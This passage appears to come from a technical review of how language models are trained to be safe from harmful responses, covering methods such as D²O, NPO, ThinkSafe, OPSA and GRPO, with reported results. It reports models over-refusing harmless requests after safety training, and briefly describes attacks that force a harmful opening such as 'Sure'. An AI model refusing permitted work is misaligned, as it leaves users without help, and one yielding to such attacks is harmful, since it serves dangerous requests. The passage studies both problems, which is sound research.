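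*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and proves that lowering one output's probability raises that of the most likely remaining output. The effect is stronger when the penalised output is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to penalising responses that already have almost no probability, which can teach the model little more but do a lot of damage. In the example, the most likely response after A and B happens to be a refusal. A real model that usually complies can word the same harmful answer in many other ways, so the most likely remaining response would often be one of those.

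Researchers studied a related kind of damage in machine unlearning, where the aim is to make a trained model forget particular data. A common method is gradient ascent, which lowers the log-probability of the unwanted text with constant force. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replaced it with the one-sided DPO loss, multiplied by $2/\beta$. The gradient is then the same as in gradient ascent, except for a weight of

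$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the response becomes less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is still 0.67 when the probability has fallen by a factor of a thousand, and 0.18 after a factor of ten billion. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while their method (NPO) also moves them away, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

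The experiments used gradient ascent and NPO to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget some of 200 invented authors. Gradient ascent soon destroyed the model's general ability and left it writing gibberish. In the easiest task, gradient ascent gave its best result after six steps. NPO was much more stable, but to forget 10% of the authors it needed an additional loss that trained the model on the authors it should remember. A moderate weight on this loss improved both forgetting and general ability, so good examples helped even though they answered different prompts.

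After NPO with this extra loss, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong facts, which is the desired result in unlearning. On a dangerous prompt, the equivalent would be a fluent recipe with different details. That recipe might be less dangerous if it didn't work, but it would not be a refusal.

### Holding on to the rest of the reference policy

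Abdolmaleki and colleagues' derivation produces a penalty that protects the other responses. When only rejected responses are available, their method maximises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{rejected}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The divergence is the reverse of the one in RLHF. It averages over the reference policy's responses, so the penalty is large when the policy's probability of producing C or D falls close to zero.

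The right value of $\kappa$ depends on the prompt. If the reference policy's unsafe share is $u$ and the labels cover all of it, the optimum is the filtered model only at $\kappa = 1/u$, which is 1.02 in the example. At $\kappa = 2$, the optimum is still 96% unsafe, because the penalty also keeps A and B likely. Below 1.02 there is no optimum, because the objective grows without limit as A and B become less likely. Abdolmaleki and colleagues recognise that $\kappa$ should vary between prompts but use a single value for simplicity. Their default for rejected-only training is 2, which suits their experiments because they usually reject half the responses.

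A weight that is too high does less harm if the developer repeats the process, each time using the trained policy as the new reference policy and having annotators label fresh samples. At $\kappa = 2$, each round doubles the safe mass as long as it is below half, so it goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and one more round can remove the remaining unsafe responses. Abdolmaleki and colleagues update the reference policy in most of their experiments, though not for this reason.

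Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that learning from rejected examples alone worked on simulated control tasks if $\kappa$ was above about 1, but could quickly collapse without the penalty. In a robot block-stacking task, imitating all the recorded behaviour earned a reward of 24. Adding a loss that favoured accepted actions raised this only to 26, while adding a loss against rejected actions raised it to 77. However, they deliberately built the dataset to make this effect strong. The recordings also contained plenty of successful stacking, so there was still good behaviour to imitate once the bad behaviour was suppressed.

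Their language experiment is further from the case of A and B. They sampled four responses per prompt from Gemma 2B, ranked them with a reward model and labelled the bottom two as rejected. Training on the rejected responses alone improved the model's reward, though more slowly than training on both accepted and rejected responses. But these labels are relative, so if all four responses to a dangerous prompt are harmful, two of them are not penalised.

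### Distributional Dispreference Optimization

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, tried to make a model safer using only responses people had labelled as harmful, because the chosen responses in public datasets were of poor quality. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they found that 47% of pairs had two unsafe responses, 16% had two safe ones, and 37% had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. In the data Meta used to align Llama 2, they put the share of pairs with two unsafe responses at 35%. The 47% presumably reflects the dataset's own labels. It is close to the rough estimate of 41% above and far below the 82% that Kumar and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

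Duan and colleagues also ran an automatic harm classifier, which flagged 8% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF and 34% of those in HH-RLHF. Kumar and colleagues' audit found the higher rate in PKU-SafeRLHF instead. The classifier seems to be weaker evidence than the audit, because it flagged only 47% of the PKU-SafeRLHF responses that annotators had labelled unsafe.

Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), replaces the chosen response in the DPO loss with an average over $K$ responses that the model generated itself:

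$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} h_\theta(y_i) - \alpha\, h_\theta(y_l)\right).$$

The general version allows different reference policies for the two terms, but the experiments used the starting model for both, with $K = 11$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. Training makes the harmful response $y_l$ less likely and the self-generated responses, or anchors, more likely. The anchors are meant to prevent the collapse in the model's language that gradient ascent causes.

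Averaging the anchors also changes how much each one counts. If DPO trained on eleven separate pairs, it would give the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so a harmful anchor that the model is moving away from would get extra weight. In D²O all eleven anchors share one weight. Duan and colleagues claim to prove that their preference probability is an upper bound on DPO's, but the proof requires the logistic function to be concave, which it isn't when the margin is negative. The bound does hold for the logarithm, which is what the loss uses.

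Duan and colleagues sampled the anchors from the model after adding one of eleven "moral instructions" to each prompt, such as to avoid dangerous or illegal content, or to make the response suitable for children. This produced 154,176 anchors from 14,016 prompts. They then removed the instructions, so the model learned to respond to the plain prompts as it had when the instructions were included.

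The table gives the results for Alpaca-7B, a model that follows instructions but has had no safety training. A cost model scored harmfulness, with scores above zero counted as unsafe, and a reward model scored helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the responses with Alpaca's and prioritised harmlessness.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
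| DPO, 14,016 pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO, about 297,000 pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |
| D²O without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |
| One-sided loss, no anchors | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| Ordinary DPO, anchors as chosen responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| Imitation of the anchors only | −1.44 | −13.53 | 41% |

D²O beat DPO on the full dataset with less than a twentieth of the human labels. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at the starting model's level. The gap was wider on Qwen2-1.5B, where harmfulness fell from 5.61 to −3.81 under D²O but only to 4.30 under DPO.

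In the fifth row, which omits the moral instructions, harmfulness fell only from 1.36 to 1.09, about 5% of the full improvement. This was worse than using no anchors, probably because an unsafe model's ordinary responses to dangerous prompts are mostly unsafe, so training raised the probability of some harmful responses while lowering that of another. D²O therefore needed no human-labelled positive examples, but it did need the better candidates that the moral instructions produced.

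Most of the improvement didn't depend on the new loss either. Ordinary DPO, with the same anchors serving as the chosen responses, reached −2.97, about three-quarters of the way from Alpaca to D²O, and lost almost no helpfulness. The harmful examples did contribute, though, since imitating the anchors alone reached only −1.44 and cut the MMLU score from 38.6 to 27.0.

The one-sided loss is the fairest test of learning from harmful responses alone. Without any chosen responses, it made the model about as harmless (−0.91) as DPO did on the same number of pairs. This is better than one might expect from the theory, and it suggests that Alpaca already gave safe responses enough probability for them to gain some of what the harmful responses lost. But the model's helpfulness score was among the lowest in the table.

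Another experiment shows how the anchors affect which safe answer the model gives. On Phi-3-mini, which was already well aligned, D²O with higher-quality anchors selected by GPT-4o hardly changed harmfulness (−15.35 against −15.13) but raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78. In the example, the harmful responses steer the model away from A and B, and the anchors largely determine whether it gives C or D.

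### Does newer work remove the need for good candidates?

The best evidence that negative examples can be enough comes from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt problems and checked its answers automatically. In one version, they trained the model only on its wrong answers by lowering their probability. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a much harder exam.

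| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

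Training on wrong answers alone, without anchors or better candidates, nearly matched GRPO on single attempts and kept more variety. This need not contradict the lesson from D²O, because both conditions for the filtered model held unusually well. The checker labelled every new response, so whenever probability moved to a different wrong answer, the next round could penalise that one too. The model also got 63% of its MATH answers right before this training, so much of its probability was already on correct answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method refines what the model already knows instead of introducing new behaviour.

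AIME is closer to a dangerous prompt that the model rarely answers safely. The success rate there rose only from 6% to 10%, though the training problems came from MATH, so the model was never penalised for its mistakes on AIME. Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declines noticeably after hundreds of training steps on wrong answers alone, and that giving correct answers a small weight prevents this. However, *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that training on only correct or only wrong answers harms reasoning.

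Standard GRPO has a particular problem when every response is bad. It subtracts the group's average reward, so a group with identical rewards produces no update. Zhu and colleagues therefore had to switch this normalisation off. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) instead gives each wrong response in such a group the reward

$$-\frac{1}{|o|} \cdot \frac{p}{\gamma - p},$$

where $|o|$ is the response's length, $p$ is its average probability per token (a geometric mean) and $\gamma$ is a constant. At $\gamma = 1$, a response with $p = 0.9$ gets nine times the penalty of an equally long one with $p = 0.5$. This seems sensible for safety as well, because it puts little pressure on responses that are already unlikely, where squeezing is worst.

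Penalising a whole response can still be too blunt. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) points out that wrong solutions often contain correct steps, which the penalty also suppresses. Harmful responses similarly contain a lot of ordinary language.

*PIPA* (2025) uses binary labels in a different way. It trains one network $f(y \mid x)$ to represent the acceptable responses and another, $g(x)$, to estimate how often a response to the prompt is acceptable. In one version, the odds that a response is acceptable are

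$$\frac{f(y \mid x)\, g(x)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(y \mid x)\,\big(1 - g(x)\big)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ is a fixed model of the unacceptable responses. If every labelled response to a prompt is unacceptable, the network can fit the labels perfectly by setting $g(x)$ close to zero, whatever $f$ is. The labels then establish that acceptable responses are rare without determining what they look like, so $f$ has to generalise from other prompts.

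Models can learn to recognise bad answers from bad examples, though. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trained part of a model to make wrong answers more likely, without showing that part any correct ones. It still learned to tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones. The full system compares this part with another trained on correct answers. This suggests that harmful responses could be very useful for training a judge, but the judge can't pick a safe response if every candidate is unsafe.

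Cheng (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without new experiments. Cheng argues that prohibitions are finite and checkable while preferences are not, and that each added prohibition shrinks the set of allowed responses until almost anything left is acceptable. This may be true of a list of rules, but in the four-response example, training against A made B more likely, so prohibiting one response can increase another harm. A finite list of prohibited categories also covers a practically endless number of harmful texts. Cheng cites D²O as evidence that models can learn from dispreferred samples alone, but this overlooks the moral instructions. Cheng accepts that helpfulness may need positive signals, which fits the choice between C and D.

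Recent safety methods mostly combine negative examples with a positive signal. In *Emergent Alignment* (2026), imitating good responses failed, but adding DPO pairs with negative examples made the training work. *AlphaAlign* (2025) needed a separate helpfulness reward to preserve general ability, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) rewards safety and helpfulness together because too much emphasis on harmlessness leads to over-refusal. *EOPSA* (2026) gets its safe targets by giving the model hints to refuse harmful requests, much as Duan and colleagues used moral instructions.

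## How can safe candidates be obtained when the model rarely produces them?

In Duan and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came from giving the model better responses to move towards. Developers can get such responses by sampling more, changing the prompt, rewriting harmful answers or taking answers from another source. Training can also run in rounds, with each improved model generating the candidates for the next round.

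### Sampling more and keeping the safe responses

The simplest option is to keep sampling until a safe response appears. If each response has a 2% chance of being safe, 149 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is practical if an automatic judge checks them. The safe responses are a fair sample from the filtered model, so in the running example they would be 75% C and 25% D. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves, as Dymetman does, that no fully safe distribution is closer to the starting model than the filtered one.

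Their test of repeated sampling is weak evidence against it, because their selection rule discarded almost every prompt on which the model needed to improve. They sampled five responses to each prompt from Qwen3-8B, kept a prompt only if all five were safe, and trained the model on the responses they kept. Its average error, which combines harmful responses on three tests with refusals of harmless requests on a fourth, rose from 19.6% to 21.3%. For a prompt with a safe mass of $s$, all five responses are safe with probability $s^5$, which is 59% when the safe mass is 90% and about three in a billion when it is 2%. If they had kept every prompt with at least one safe response, the same five samples would have retained about 10% of the prompts with a safe mass of 2%.

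### Asking the model for a safe answer

Lee and colleagues' main method puts an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and to refuse it. A guard model (a classifier trained to detect unsafe text) removes any responses that are still unsafe. They then train the model to give the remaining responses without the instruction, much as Duan and colleagues did with their moral instructions. On Qwen3-8B, the average error fell to 4.5%.

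An instruction can change which safe responses the model gives, as well as how many. Suppose the instruction makes the model in the running example give C 80% of the time, D 5%, and harmful responses 15%. Safe responses are then 42 times as common as before, but the share of them that are D, the response people would like best, has dropped from 25% to 6%. Lee and colleagues bound this kind of distortion in terms of KL divergence, which is only 0.13 here despite the large drop in D's share.

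Over-refusal is a related problem, and its measured rate depends on the test set. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-8B with the ThinkSafe method and found that it refused only 1.3% of the harmless requests in XSTest. But it refused 14.9% of another set of harmless prompts, up from 0.5% before training.

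The wording of the instruction matters a good deal. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured each one's flip rate, the share of harmful prompts on which adding it turned an unsafe response into a safe one. They then trained three models with three instructions whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. For each model, a higher flip rate meant fewer harmful responses after training. Three instructions aren't many, but measuring flip rates takes little compute and no training, so it seems well worth doing before training a model.

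These methods all rely on the model already being able to recognise harm. Lee and colleagues warn that a model without earlier safety training may lack this ability. Duan and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since Alpaca-7B had no dedicated safety training and still gave useful responses when instructed.

### Rewriting a harmful answer

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from harmful responses. A model trained only to be helpful responds to a harmful prompt, criticises its response in light of a written principle, and rewrites it. It then repeats the process with other principles. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the rewritten responses, which made safe responses common before it sampled pairs from that model and had an AI judge choose the less harmful response in each.

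Rewriting can be much more efficient than sampling again. If each rewrite turns an unsafe response into a safe one half the time, four rewrites reduce the unsafe share in the running example from 98% to 6%. Four extra independent samples would still leave a 90% chance of having no safe response. The 50% success rate is an assumption, and it would be far too high for a model that can't identify what is wrong with its answer.

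Later methods also correct unsafe output. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), *UnsafeChain* (2025) collects prompts that drew unsafe output and builds corrected answers to them. In *ERPO*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) give the model the opening of a harmful answer and train it to correct itself within the same response, first reasoning about safety and then giving a safe answer. In their preference pairs, they rank correct reasoning above reasoning that starts wrongly and recovers, and rank both above reasoning that stays wrong.

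This addresses a weakness of training on whole safe answers. A model that has only seen refusals that start from the first word may continue a harmful answer once it has begun one. Feng and colleagues tested this by forcing Llama-3-8B to start its answers with harmful text. The attack succeeded on 69% of HarmBench prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 19% after their own fine-tuning. The reasoning itself may account for some of the difference.

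### Answers from people or stronger models

A developer can also get safe answers from people or from a stronger model. Lee and colleagues compared several such datasets with their own on Qwen3-4B, a model that reasons at length before answering:

| Training data | HarmBench: harmful responses | XSTest: harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 0.8% | 74.5 |
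| Fixed refusals with almost no reasoning | 33.1% | 32.0% | 74.3 |
| SafeChain, from a larger DeepSeek model | 43.7% | 2.0% | 73.9 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 selected answers from a larger model | 33.7% | 6.8% | 74.6 |
| The model's own answers under a refusal instruction | 9.6% | 2.8% | 77.2 |

The fixed refusals show the danger of blanket refusal. On the smallest Qwen3 model, they raised the share of harmless requests refused to 84%.

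Training on SafeChain made Qwen3-4B more harmful, even though the dataset consists of safe answers. Lee and colleagues argue that such data works poorly because another model's answers are unlike anything the trained model would write. But SafeChain was also filtered to keep only prompts for which all five responses were safe, so it probably contains few of the prompts on which models fail. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

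A cleaner test trained each of two similar-sized models on the data the other had generated under refusal instructions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's average error fell by 14.3 points when it trained on Qwen3-1.7B's answers, while Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points in reasoning when it trained on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's. So poor fit is a drawback even when the other model is no larger, but another model's answers can still teach safety. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 produced a safer model than ThinkSafe did, with an average error of 13.6% against 19.1%, although the STAR-1 model refused 12% of the harmless requests.

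In preference training, the source of the chosen response seems to matter even more. *More is Less* varied only the responses to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives the share of 100 AdvBench attacks that produced a response with the worst possible harm score.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen, from the dataset | Model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% |
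| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from eleven models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Human-chosen, from the dataset | Human-rejected, from the dataset | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 16% | 3% | 29% |

In the fourth and last rows, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. The last row is the best evidence for repeated sampling, but its models had already had supervised training that included 50,000 safety examples, so their probability of giving a safe response was presumably well above 2%.

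*More is Less* attributes the results in the top three rows to superficial differences between GPT-4o's responses and the model's own, and a simple linear classifier could indeed separate the two almost perfectly. Matching the responses for length, removing odd formatting and matching for relevance all failed to help, so nobody has identified which difference is responsible.

Another, simpler explanation is that in the top three rows the model's own response is always the rejected one, even when it is a good refusal. Training on such a pair makes refusals less likely. Kumar and colleagues' audit also found that many of the human-chosen responses are harmful. Results were much better where a reward model could choose either response, even with eleven models contributing. A developer who takes safe answers from other sources should therefore check that the rejected answer is actually worse.

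### Is a safe chosen response enough?

All three failed DPO attempts in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the report on a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, used pairs that preferred harmless responses to harmful ones:

- The first used off-policy pairs from a public Portuguese collection, on the previous generation of the model. It over-optimised and didn't improve safety.
- The second, on the same model, used on-policy pairs that set a good refusal against the harmful answer the model had actually given.
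- The third used about 28,400 pairs from other sources on the new model, again without success.

Only the second attempt has reported figures. After 153 steps at $\beta = 0.1$, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. But when tested on 16 harmful prompts that it hadn't seen in training, it refused none of them.

The reported figures suggest how this could happen. At this $\beta$, a margin of 1.03 means that the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's had risen by a factor of about 30,000. The refusals had become roughly 5,000 times as likely, and the harmful answers about a sixth as likely. A particular refusal of a few dozen words could easily start out with a probability of one in a trillion, and 5,000 times that is still negligible. The model can also word a harmful answer in many other ways.

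The chosen responses became more likely, so this was not likelihood displacement. Training moved the model in the right direction but either didn't go far enough or made its changes in the wrong place. The report favours the second explanation, pointing to the first word of the response.

Supervised training on safe answers worked where DPO had failed. The final version used 1,539 refusals, 280 examples of helping with harmless but sensitive requests, and 1,700 general examples. The model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts, up from about 1–3%, and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. Manual inspection found that only one of the 218 responses actually helped with a harmful request. The general examples were essential. When they made up only 11% of the data in an earlier version, the model refused all 16 harmful test prompts but also half of the harmless ones.

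DPO can teach refusal, since it worked well on Kumar and colleagues' filtered pairs. Their models had once been safe, though, which may have made refusals easier to recover. The Manacá attempts were small, and a test on 16 prompts can't rule out a true refusal rate of up to about 17%.

Feng and colleagues tested the two kinds of training in sequence. They had GPT-4o write reasoning that uses safety rules to explain why a request is harmful or harmless. They fine-tuned models on this reasoning followed by a safe answer, then applied DPO. The table shows how often plain harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded.

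| Training | Llama-3-8B, base model | Llama-3-8B, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 23.75% | 18.75% |
| DPO without the reasoning | 47.5% | 26.25% |
| Supervised training with safety reasoning | 11.25% | 7.5% |
| The same, then DPO | 0% | 7.5% |

DPO removed the remaining failures on the base model but did not improve the chat model further. All the rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of 80 prompts, so the drop from 11.25% to 0% is about nine prompts. In the second row, DPO made the base model much worse. These results fit the view that supervised training should first make safe answers common, so that comparisons can then refine them. But the reasoning changes both stages at once, so it could explain much of the benefit.

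### Training on fresh samples

All the methods above prepare a dataset before training starts. Online methods collect comparisons while the model is changing. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that collecting comparisons this way reveals bad responses that a fixed dataset would miss.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a version from Google DeepMind that works like this:

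1. The current model writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. An annotator sees two of the sixteen and chooses one.
3. These choices update a reward model.
4. The reward model scores all sixteen responses, and the language model trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as well as the pair that the annotator saw.
5. The updated language model responds to the next 64 prompts.

The most efficient form of this method, which shows annotators the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are least certain, used fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF on 200,000. A large reward model simulated the annotators, and the prompts covered topics such as writing, coding and maths, so the result doesn't directly concern safety. The fourth step still looks useful when safe responses are rare. If each response has a 2% chance of being safe, sixteen samples include at least one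 safe response 28% of the time, compared with 4% for two samples. But the reward model has to score a refusal above the unsafe responses after training on very few comparisons that include one.

Fresh samples don't change what training aims at. Calandriello and colleagues prove that under the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF solution is a point at which online DPO can come to rest, just as for ordinary DPO. In the running example at $\beta = 1$, that policy is still 74% unsafe. To get further, the developer has to lower $\beta$ or let each round's policy become the next reference policy. If annotators' choices reveal the true rewards in every round, the second option gives:

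| Rounds completed | Safe mass | Pairs with one safe and one unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% |
| 1 | 26% | 38% |
| 2 | 86% | 24% |
| 3 | 99% | 2% |

The main advantage of sampling online is that informative pairs become more common (last column). Only 4% of pairs are informative at first, but after one round they are almost ten times as common. A fixed dataset from the starting model would stay at 4% throughout.

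### Can milder harm lead to safety?

The table assumes that annotators see at least a few safe responses at the start. It is possible to do without them if harm comes in small degrees. Suppose responses to a prompt vary in severity with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, following a normal distribution, and that a response is safe at 0 or below. The chance of sampling a safe one is less than one in a quadrillion. Now let the reward fall by 1 for each point of severity. At $\beta = 1$, one round multiplies the distribution by $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is now the severity, and

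$$e^{-(s-8)^2/2}\; e^{-s} \;\propto\; e^{-(s-7)^2/2}.$$

The average drops from 8 to 7 and the spread stays the same. After six rounds, the average is 2 and 2.3% of the samples are safe, although nobody could have found a safe response at the start.

This works only if the judge can distinguish between degrees of harm and each step towards milder harm also makes still milder text more likely. The second condition is doubtful for refusals, because a model may produce nothing between a vague recipe and a refusal. In the simplest model of the running example, training on B over A made refusals rarer, so further sampling would find fewer of them. Whether real models behave more like the smooth example or like A and B is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by prompt.

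Graded rewards have a cost as well. *CoRPO* (2025) observes that GRPO can reinforce a failed answer just because the rest of its group is worse. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. In a group with five copies of A (reward 0) and three of B (reward 1), B has an advantage of about +1.3, so the model learns to give B. *CoRPO* argues that a failed answer should never get a positive advantage. This rule would be right for A and B, but it would also stop the model from moving gradually to less harmful responses in the smooth example, because every step before the last reinforces a harmful response.

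Some recent work uses graded scores. For safety prompts, *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has a judge score responses on a five-point scale for both safety and helpfulness. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) penalises robot plans according to the kind of failure, with a smaller penalty the longer a plan stays valid. It also starts with easier problems.

### When every sample scores zero

A yes-or-no safety reward gives both A and B a score of 0, so every advantage in an entirely unsafe group is zero and GRPO's reward provides no gradient. The same happens when every response in a group is safe. In the running example, a group of eight responses from the reference policy is entirely unsafe 85% of the time.

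Chen and colleagues, half of whose groups were entirely unsafe, also noticed that the unsafe responses to difficult prompts became more varied during training. Their explanation is that when the reward has no effect, only the regularisers remain. These are the KL penalty, with weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$, and often a bonus for varied output, with weight $\lambda_H$. If the model can reach only unsafe responses, the optimum is

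$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H},$$

which is flatter than the reference policy. With equal weights, the split between A and B would go from 61–39 to 56–44.

The conclusion assumes that safe responses are out of reach. Applying the same formula to all four responses raises the total probability of the safe ones from 2% to 12%. Encouraging variety could therefore help a model that already refuses occasionally, though it evidently didn't help enough in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

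Researchers training models on mathematics have met the same problem. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models did worse when more problems had no correct attempt, with a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints. This doesn't show that the missing signal caused the poor performance, because a weaker model would fail every attempt at more problems anyway. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum that brings hard problems within the model's reach. For safety, that could mean starting with requests that the model already sometimes refuses.

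Another remedy is to add a good answer to the group, which for safety would be a refusal or a safe, helpful answer. *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains a model to judge preferences about emotion, adds the correct answer whenever every attempt is wrong. The correct answer gets an advantage of $+u$ and each wrong one gets $-u$, so the combined push against the wrong answers is several times as strong as the push towards the correct one. This risks the squeezing effect.

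Chen and colleagues instead add a supervised term that raises the probability of a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt, regardless of what the sampled group contains. The reference answers come from the ThinkSafe data. On Qwen3-8B, their full method, Beacon, had an average error of 1.9%, compared with 15.5% for GRPO and 12.5% for supervised training followed by GRPO. Three general fixes for groups with little contrast had average errors of 16.1% to 16.5%, slightly worse than GRPO itself. Weaker starting models remained a problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B still gave harmful responses to 31% of HarmBench prompts after Beacon.

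It is less clear how much of the gain came from the safe answers. Adding them to a partial version of Beacon raised the share of safe responses during training from 24% to 50%. But when Chen and colleagues removed only the safe answers from the full method, the share stayed at 50%, and the average error was 4.7%, still far below GRPO's. The rest of the method includes a reward model whose continuous safety scores can differ even when every response in a group is unsafe. These scores may therefore account for much of the gain.

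### A signal for every word

Fu and colleagues avoid the zero-signal problem by training without rewards. Their method, OPSA, uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and adds the best safety instruction from their search to the start of the teacher's prompt. The student, the model being trained, receives the prompt without the instruction and writes a response. At every word, training moves the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. Even a harmful response is useful for training, because the teacher would have continued it differently at some point.

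Most of the difference between teacher and student lies in the first ten tokens, particularly in openings that signal compliance, such as "Sure". The Manacá report suggested that DPO may have failed to change these tokens. Compared with supervised training on ThinkSafe answers, OPSA raised a combined safety score by an average of 4.0 points across five models, and reasoning by 3.0. With OPSA, attacks that force a harmful opening stopped working altogether on two of the models. But attacks that adapt to the model's replies worked better against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on three of the five.

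Lee and colleagues tried the same kind of training on the smallest Qwen3 model, with less favourable results. The average error was 28.9%, against 29.7% for ThinkSafe, but training took 37 hours instead of about three, including data generation. GRPO took 21 hours and had an average error of 37.0%. Lee and colleagues used their standard refusal instruction and trained only a small adapter, whereas Fu and colleagues searched for a good instruction and trained the whole model, which gained them 5.5 points on the combined score for the same model. The quality of the instruction probably explains part of the difference, because a model can't learn safer answers from a teacher that still answers harmfully.
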